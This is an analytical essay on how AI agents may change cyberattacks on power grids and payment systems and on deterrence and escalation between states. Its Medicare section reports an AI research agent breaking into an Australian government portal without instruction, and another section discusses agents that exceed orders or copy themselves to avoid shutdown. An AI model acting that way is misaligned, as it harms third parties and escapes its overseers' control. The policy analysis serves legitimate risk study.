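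On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Artex was the tool attracting the most attention. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This finding is consistent with Horne's remark three weeks earlier, because attackers can become much busier without using any of the newly discovered flaws.

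The finding is compatible with AISI's report, a week later, of models doing original security research. The NCSC was describing criminals and spies who relied largely on cheap open models or illicitly resold access, whereas AISI had tested the newest OpenAI models with their safeguards off. If open models do catch up in 2027, the NCSC's finding of "not novel" could quickly become outdated.

Official forecasts for infrastructure are pessimistic but general. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. That prediction covers attacks that utilities block as well as those that cause blackouts. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is highly likely to make hostile groups faster and more efficient, but unlikely to change their goals.

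### The warning on payment systems

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole, published a formal warning about advanced AI on 16 July (*Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board*, 2026). The Board said it was essential to protect major payment and settlement systems from flaws that AI might find. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, and the Board thinks AI can now do it in minutes or hours.

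The Board's most specific concern is the repair of software flaws. Banks normally test an update before installing it, because a faulty one can itself stop payments. If AI reveals many serious flaws at once, a bank may have to choose between leaving them open and installing updates it has not tested properly. AI could therefore contribute to a payment outage without anyone attacking the bank. The Board also worries that many institutions use the same software and suppliers, so one flaw could affect them all at the same time. The New York Fed study raised a similar danger.

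The Board expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short to medium term. This is an expert judgement about what AI could do, as the Board gives no probability and cites no case in which hackers used AI to stop a payment system. The judgement is reasonable because a criminal can adopt a new tool immediately, while a bank has to test it and satisfy regulators first. The European Central Bank had already told large banks to prepare plans by 31 October for dealing with such threats.

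### From an intrusion to a controlled blackout

Learning to operate a grid's control systems has taken attackers longer than breaking in. Sandworm spent about 19 months preparing for the 2015 blackout, roughly five on breaking in and 14 on learning the control systems. If AI had cut the break-in to a single day, the preparation would still have taken 14 months. If it had instead cut the learning time by nine-tenths, the preparation would have taken less than seven months. How much AI speeds up such an attack therefore depends mainly on how quickly it can learn a particular site.

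Help Net Security presents this kind of knowledge as the main remaining obstacle for attackers. It also reports a fear at the Russian security company Kaspersky that industrial firms are disclosing this knowledge by asking public AI models for help with engineering problems. Whether that helps attackers depends on what the models' developers do with those conversations. The Booz Allen and Frenos results are more direct evidence that models can figure out unfamiliar industrial systems, at least in a laboratory or from good documents.

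Controlling the effects of an attack is a separate problem from causing them, since an attacker can't rehearse on the real grid. The reported tests measured whether a model reached its objective, so they provide little evidence of whether it could keep an outage small or end it on time. Sabin notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack might interrupt service. An agent that sends 1,500 commands an hour could easily cause an unplanned blackout.

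Even if AI speeds up hacking, crews can still close breakers by hand to restore power. A long blackout requires damage to heavy equipment. Sandworm apparently tried to cause such damage in 2016 but failed because it used the wrong network addresses. An AI system might well catch such a mistake, but it would still have to defeat protective devices at several sites before anyone disconnected them. No published test has shown a model doing that against a staffed control room.

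### From an intrusion to a lasting payment failure

Briefly interrupting payments is easier than causing a controlled blackout, because the attacker does not need to understand how clearing works. In Ghana and Iran, the operators of shared systems suspended services themselves to contain an intrusion. AI agents that broke into several banks or payment companies at once could lead a cautious central bank to suspend services too, even if the agents never reached the system that settles payments.

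Making the failure last is much harder. AI can't delete offline copies of the records, and such copies let Bank Sepah restore card payments within days. Central bank loans can also keep other banks making payments in the meantime.

Falsified records would do longer-lasting harm, but to produce them an attacker has to stay hidden for weeks and alter balances in ways that banks would miss when they routinely compare records with one another. The speed that made Artex productive is a disadvantage here because a burst of commands is easy to notice. A slower agent might do better. Thomas points out that AI can easily be patient, and a model that can learn an unfamiliar industrial system could perhaps also learn a bank's accounting checks. None of the tests by AISI, Booz Allen or Frenos involved a clearing system, so there is no comparable evidence of how well an agent would do against one.

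## Whether AI lowers the threshold for attacks on infrastructure

States hold back from attacking a rival's grid or banks partly because an intrusion takes work and partly because they fear how the victim would respond. AI agents can now do much of that work, but AI lowers the threshold for an attack, meaning the point at which a state decides to go ahead, only if it changes how states weigh the effort and the likely response together. It might do so in six main ways, and researchers disagree about whether the overall effect would be to escalate conflict between states or reduce it.

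### The decision to attack

A simple formula helps to separate the possible effects. Suppose a state attacks if

p × B > c + q × R

where p is the chance of success, B the benefit of success, c the cost of the attack, q the chance that the victim retaliates and R the harm from retaliation. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration, and B is 10 in every row.

| Situation | p | c | q | R | p × B | c + q × R | Decision |
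|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | Hold back |
| AI only halves the cost | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | Hold back, just |
| AI only improves the chance of success | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | Attack |
| AI does both | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Attack |
| AI does both, but retaliation would be severe | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20 | 3 | 6.5 | Hold back |

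In this example, the state attacks if the attack becomes more reliable, but not if it only becomes cheaper. If retaliation would be severe, the state holds back even with both improvements. Even if the attack in the last row cost nothing, the state would go ahead only if the chance of success exceeded 60 percent. The state could also try to hide its role, but it would need to reduce the chance of retaliation to below 12.5 percent.

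The formula leaves out a lot, including the tendency of p and R to rise together, since a more successful attack usually does more harm. It also assumes that holding back does a government no harm, but a government that expects to lose a war may disagree.

### Lower cost and less skill

Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes a future class of "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". Each could run a campaign that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and costs at least a million dollars. The article suggests that they could be feasible before the end of the decade, and that a middling criminal group might eventually have skills that only the NSA's best hackers have today.

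Lennart Maschmeyer, who proposed the subversive trilemma, thinks this confuses efficiency with effectiveness. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026), he uses efficiency to mean doing more with less, and effectiveness to mean reliably getting the intended result without being caught. AI makes hackers more efficient but does not clearly make them more effective. An AI system called XBOW topped a ranking of the world's best hackers in June 2025 after submitting almost 1,000 software flaws, but many were basic. The hackers who used AI against the Mexican government had to type more than 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, a group using ordinary methods had taken more than 15 times as much Mexican government data. In terms of the formula, AI had reduced c but had not clearly raised p.

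Maschmeyer published that argument the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, drawing on evidence that ran only to early 2025. The claim that AI models struggle with original work looks weaker now that models have written their own tools and taken over a fairly secure test network. There has been no fair test of the claim that they struggle to deceive defenders, because nobody was monitoring that network.

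Cost was also never the main obstacle for large states. Russia, for example, had the resources to spend 19 months preparing a six-hour blackout. Cheaper attacks matter more to small states and criminal groups, which previously could not afford a serious attempt. But a small state has more to fear from retaliation if it attacks a powerful one, so it may remain in the last row of the table however cheap hacking becomes.

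### More operations at once

A shortage of skilled hackers limits how many operations a state can run. In an analysis cited by Just Security, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment found that Russian cyberattacks became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, once the hackers had used up what they had prepared. A state with AI agents could run operations against a whole sector at once and sustain them. The Artex campaigns of autumn 2026 suggest that this is already possible for spying.

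Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, extend this argument by comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If AI lets an attacker disrupt systems faster than the victim can repair them, outages that are each reversible add up to lasting damage. They therefore expect AI to loosen the limits on speed, intensity and control that the trilemma describes. Two of the paper's five authors work for Dreadnode, which builds AI agents for offensive hacking.

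Repeating a remote attack on a power grid is difficult because once crews have disconnected the control system and are running the grid by hand, the attacker can't open the breakers remotely again. Ukrainian power companies went without their automation for almost a year after the 2015 attack. Banks can't process millions of card payments by hand, so repeated attacks could do them more lasting harm. The two attacks on Iran's banks in June 2026 came ten days apart, although there is no evidence that the attackers used AI.

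### How misreadings add up

More operations also give victims more chances to misread one, for example by mistaking spying for the start of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each incident has a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerously misread. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous misreading among n incidents is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 10 percent for 20 incidents and 63 percent for 200.

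A 0.5 percent chance of a dangerous misreading per incident is probably much too high for ordinary intrusions. At that rate, the chance of getting through 1,000 incidents without one would be less than 1 percent. Rivals have surely broken into one another's networks far more than 1,000 times, and no such misreading is publicly known to have led one state to attack another with force. But 0.5 percent could be too low for a blackout during a military crisis.

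The incidents are also not fully independent. A campaign against 200 organisations is closer to one incident than to 200, because a government that understands the first few intrusions largely understands the rest. How officials interpret an intrusion also depends on their government's relations with the suspected state at the time.

A second version of the example takes this into account. Suppose that one year in ten is a crisis year, and that each incident has a 5 percent chance of being dangerously misread in a crisis year and no chance in other years. The average is still 0.5 percent. But the chance of at least one misreading in any given year is now about 6 percent with 20 incidents and 10 percent with 200, so the extra incidents add much less risk than in the first version. In a crisis year, though, the chance rises from 64 percent with 20 incidents to near certainty with 200. If this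 version is closer to the truth, extra AI-driven intrusions are a modest danger in calm years but a serious one when two states are already close to fighting.

### The American outages of November 2026

One incident can also change how people interpret the next. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, several of the largest computer systems in the United States failed one after another. McMillan (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal article *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* that more than 450 million Microsoft 365 users could not send or receive email. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. Three days after that, a fault at JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, delayed transactions at several banks. On 17 November, the NSA had trouble with a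 network it uses for classified messages.

The United States had been at war with Iran earlier in the year, and many people suspected an attack. *Six Days in November*, a commentator's newsletter, reports that viral videos linked the outages to Iranian sabotage of supermarket freezers in Europe and called it cyber war (Grech, 2026). An internet analyst described the mood to McMillan as "hysteria".

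Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, disagreed, telling Congress that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). At the FAA, workers replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable had flooded an older network with data. JPMorgan blamed a software bug. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced its failure to a "latent defect" in a network fix. Clayton attributed the NSA's problem to urgent repairs of flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

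Senators from both parties said the pattern of outages needed more explanation, according to The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026). Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science, told ABC News that nobody had "fully explained anything". The official account is still the most plausible, because each organisation that gave a cause described an ordinary technical failure of its own.

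Parts of the public misread the outages, but the government apparently did not, which is mildly reassuring. However, these outages were easy to interpret correctly, because the owners of the failed systems knew what work they had just done on them, officials had several days to investigate, and nobody was demanding an immediate military decision. The same outages would have been much harder to interpret calmly during a standoff over Taiwan.

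The outages also show how AI can cause false alarms without any attacker. AI tools find flaws, staff hurry to install the repairs, and the repairs break something. In a month of failed updates, staff might also mistake a real attack for another bad repair, much as staff at the smaller Polish heating plant blamed a contractor. The intruder would then remain in the network.

### Less time to decide

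AI agents work in minutes, and Just Security warns that a faster pace could make inadvertent escalation harder to contain. In Axios' *The Big One*, Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worries that AI may soon carry out attacks, detect them and brief leaders about them, and that those leaders could come to trust it enough to "push the Big Red Button".

However, a fast attack does not require a fast response. Leaders facing a nuclear strike have only minutes because the strike could destroy the weapons they would use to retaliate. A blackout in a city leaves those weapons intact, so the government can wait for investigators. Poland's allies waited more than six months before imposing sanctions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) considers an existing list of features of cyber conflict, which includes moving at network speed tactically and more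 slowly at the level of campaigns and strategy. AI mainly speeds up the tactical part.

The time pressure is more serious if an attack disables military communications or air defences, or if the power fails as helicopters arrive, as in Caracas. Governments can also create this pressure themselves by allowing AI systems to retaliate automatically, since an exchange of attacks could then be well under way before any official had decided to start one.

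### Shared tools and mistaken blame

Analysts often identify hackers by their tools. This is harder when Chinese state hackers and a thief stealing data from Korean banks use the same program, or when an AI model writes the code. A state that expects to be mistaken for a criminal gang has less reason to fear retaliation. In the first row of the table, the state would attack if the chance of retaliation fell from 30 percent to below 20 percent, even if AI improved nothing else.

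But investigators have other evidence that AI-written code does not hide, such as payments for domain names. CERT Polska linked the attack on Poland to Static Tundra mainly through hijacked servers and routers, and American authorities traced QTFY through email accounts and payments. Governments also have spies and intercepted messages.

Weak evidence may also fail to protect the attacker, since the cadets in Sukin and Hedgecock's experiments retaliated more often, though more mildly, when an attack was deniable. Shared tools could also shift blame to an innocent state without reducing the chance that the victim retaliates against someone. This endangers bystanders more than attackers, and an attacker would not consider it unless they cared about the wider conflict.

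### Agents that exceed their orders

An AI agent could also cause an outage that no leader ordered. Paul Nakasone, the former head of Cyber Command, told Axios that a state might enter the systems behind a rival's food or water supply, intending only to gain access, then lose control of an agent and cause an outage by accident. According to Just Security, an agent might drift from its objective because of a design flaw, an adversary might subvert it, or several agents might interact in unexpected ways.

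Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider a more extreme case, in which a military agent copies itself to computers around the world so that switching off any one of them does not stop it. They expect an arms race to push states into using such agents before testing them properly. They acknowledge that no state is publicly known to have deployed a fully autonomous one, and that running a large AI model across scattered computers would be slow and difficult.

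Critics say such agents would be too fragile to work without supervision. Dubber and Lazar reply that software can interpret network traffic more easily than a robot can interpret a battlefield. They also point out that NotPetya and WannaCry, another malware outbreak of 2017, caused more than $14 billion in damage even though neither could adapt. This is good evidence that destructive software can spread out of control, but much weaker evidence that an agent could survive a worldwide effort to remove it or deliberately operate an unfamiliar power grid. NotPetya's victims also responded with sanctions rather than force.

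Fear of losing control could even raise the threshold for attack, since leaders may refuse to approve an operation whose effects they cannot predict. The Bush administration held back from a cyberattack on Iraq's banks in 2003 for that reason.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian government system without being told to. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, read public and non-public files, and created a small test file on the server.

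The direct harm was slight. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or the wider government network. But it took a long time for anyone to notice the breach. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where the message went unseen for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email and three months after the breach occurred.

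OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that official procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for an incident like this one. It also mentions incidents outside Australia comparable to the one involving the Medicare agent.

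A company's research agent provides limited evidence about how military agents would behave. A military would probably give an agent fewer targets and supervise it more closely, and the Medicare agent did not interrupt any service. However, the breach confirms that an agent with a harmless task can choose a harmful method. An agent sent to map a power company's network might likewise try a method that trips a breaker.

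The breach caused no international crisis because OpenAI admitted it and is based in a friendly country. If an AI agent run by the Chinese military had breached an Australian power company during a crisis over Taiwan, Australian officials would have had little reason to believe it was an accident. The agent's owner might also have been unable to explain what happened. If Australia had discovered OpenAI's breach the next morning and asked the company about it, OpenAI could honestly have said it knew nothing.

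### Access that may not last

If AI helps defenders find intruders, attackers may feel more pressure to use hidden access before they lose it, especially if they have already decided to fight. But AI could also reduce this pressure by making access easier to replace. A state that can regain access within weeks has less reason to use it early than one that would need another year.

Maschmeyer expects states to attempt fewer cyberattacks as better defences make success harder, but warns that some may gamble on a rare, dramatic strike. The formula shows why. With the costs in the first row of the table, a state with a 20 percent chance of success attacks only if the benefit exceeds 12.5. If better defences cut that chance to 10 percent, the benefit has to exceed 25. Small attacks are then no longer worthwhile, and only very ambitious ones remain. Those are also the attacks most likely to provoke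 a military response, which should deter all but the most desperate governments.

### Whether AI will calm conflict between states

Maschmeyer makes the most developed case that AI will calm cyber conflict between states. The argument is that AI helps defenders more than attackers, because attacks depend on deception and AI is better at detecting deception than at producing it. Large organisations also have more data for AI to analyse, so the defender's advantage should grow with the importance of the target. Cyberattacks would then become less useful compared with missiles, and states would use them less often.

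The theory holds only if both sides adopt AI, defenders repair the flaws it finds, and developers keep relying on today's kind of language model. The second condition is the most doubtful. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. The November outages showed that repairs can also cause problems.

The theory also applies best to large, well-funded defenders. Maschmeyer expects poorly defended organisations to suffer more, mostly from criminals. But infrastructure includes many such organisations, and states attack them too. The water utilities in Minnesota and the Polish wind farms were small sites with weak defences. A state that can no longer break into a national grid operator could attack dozens of small utilities instead, so AI might shift the conflict to easier targets without reducing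 it.

The opposing camp is divided. Just Security does not expect autonomous agents to end the restraint that states have shown, and considers accidental nuclear escalation unlikely but potentially disastrous. Bahrami and colleagues think cyberattacks could come to rival bombing. Dubber and Lazar mainly worry that states will lose control of agents that copy themselves. They expect states to build such agents anyway, partly to have a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed or cut off the government. They think this would especially tempt small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. But as with other hidden access, a state would find it hard to advertise a dead hand without helping rivals to close the access it depends on.

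Lohn reviewed nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and found no single answer to which side AI will help. Lohn lists 44 likely effects and calls the study's assessments preliminary, but also notes that a state could gain influence by threatening cyberattacks even if actual attacks became less likely.

On present evidence, AI probably lowers the threshold for limited attacks on weakly defended targets, especially by states that expect little retaliation. The case that it lowers the threshold for causing a long blackout in a powerful country is much weaker, because easier hacking does not make a retaliatory airstrike less of a deterrent. Accidental escalation may be the larger risk. The seven former officials and experts whom Axios interviewed tended to think it at least as likely as a targeted attack, but this is a small sample of opinion.

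### Human approval, target limits and hotlines

Just Security proposes requiring senior US officials to approve high-risk operations by autonomous agents, with a written risk assessment, much as they already do for covert action. The delay would matter little, because an attack that takes months to prepare can wait an hour for a decision. But an approval rule would not have stopped the Medicare agent, since nobody knew there was anything to approve. The agent itself has to be unable to take a destructive step until a person allows it, which is hard to guarantee for software designed to get around other people's safeguards.

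Human approval is also hard to obtain during attacks on the networks that matter most. Many industrial control systems have no connection to the internet, so an AI agent inside one might be unable to ask its operators for permission. The operators would be tempted to approve the attack in advance, when they knew less about what it would do. And if officials routinely accept an AI system's advice, as Inglis fears, their approval adds little protection.

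Limits on targets could help in a narrower way. A proposal in Just Security would have states promise not to use autonomous agents against the systems that control nuclear weapons, and confirm that existing norms against attacking critical infrastructure cover such agents. The nuclear pledge has better prospects because every nuclear power has an interest in it, but an agent might not detect that a particular substation supplies a missile base. The infrastructure norms are voluntary, and states already keep hidden access to one another's grids despite them.

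A complete ban would be even harder. Dubber and Lazar argue that states could not check one another's compliance, because revealing a hacking method makes it useless. They also argue that leaked software spreads in a way that nuclear material cannot. But a state can benefit from restricting its own agents without verifying what its rivals do, because the restrictions also reduce the chance that it will start a crisis by mistake.

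Crisis hotlines have been of doubtful use for deliberate attacks, which the attacker usually wants to deny. They should be more useful when a runaway AI agent causes the attack, because its owner wants the victim to believe it was a mistake. The Medicare breach shows that the owner must also notice the attack quickly and that the warning must reach someone with the authority to act on it. The Australian review recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". Such rules apply to companies and would not bind a foreign military.

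A hotline would also let a state that had cut a rival's power on purpose call and claim that its AI agent had malfunctioned. An honest caller could offer the agent's records as proof, but they would reveal how it got in and perhaps which other systems it was in. A government might share them to prevent a war, but probably not to settle a dispute over a short outage.

Dubber and Lazar recommend separating critical networks from one another, keeping manual controls and storing essential records offline. These are old measures, and they depend less on anyone's honesty than the other remedies do. They limit the damage whether the attack was deliberate or an accident. They can also deter attacks by reducing what an attacker stands to gain. In the table's fourth row, where AI has made the attack cheaper and more reliable, the state would once again choose not to attack if such measures cut the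 benefit from 10 to 6.
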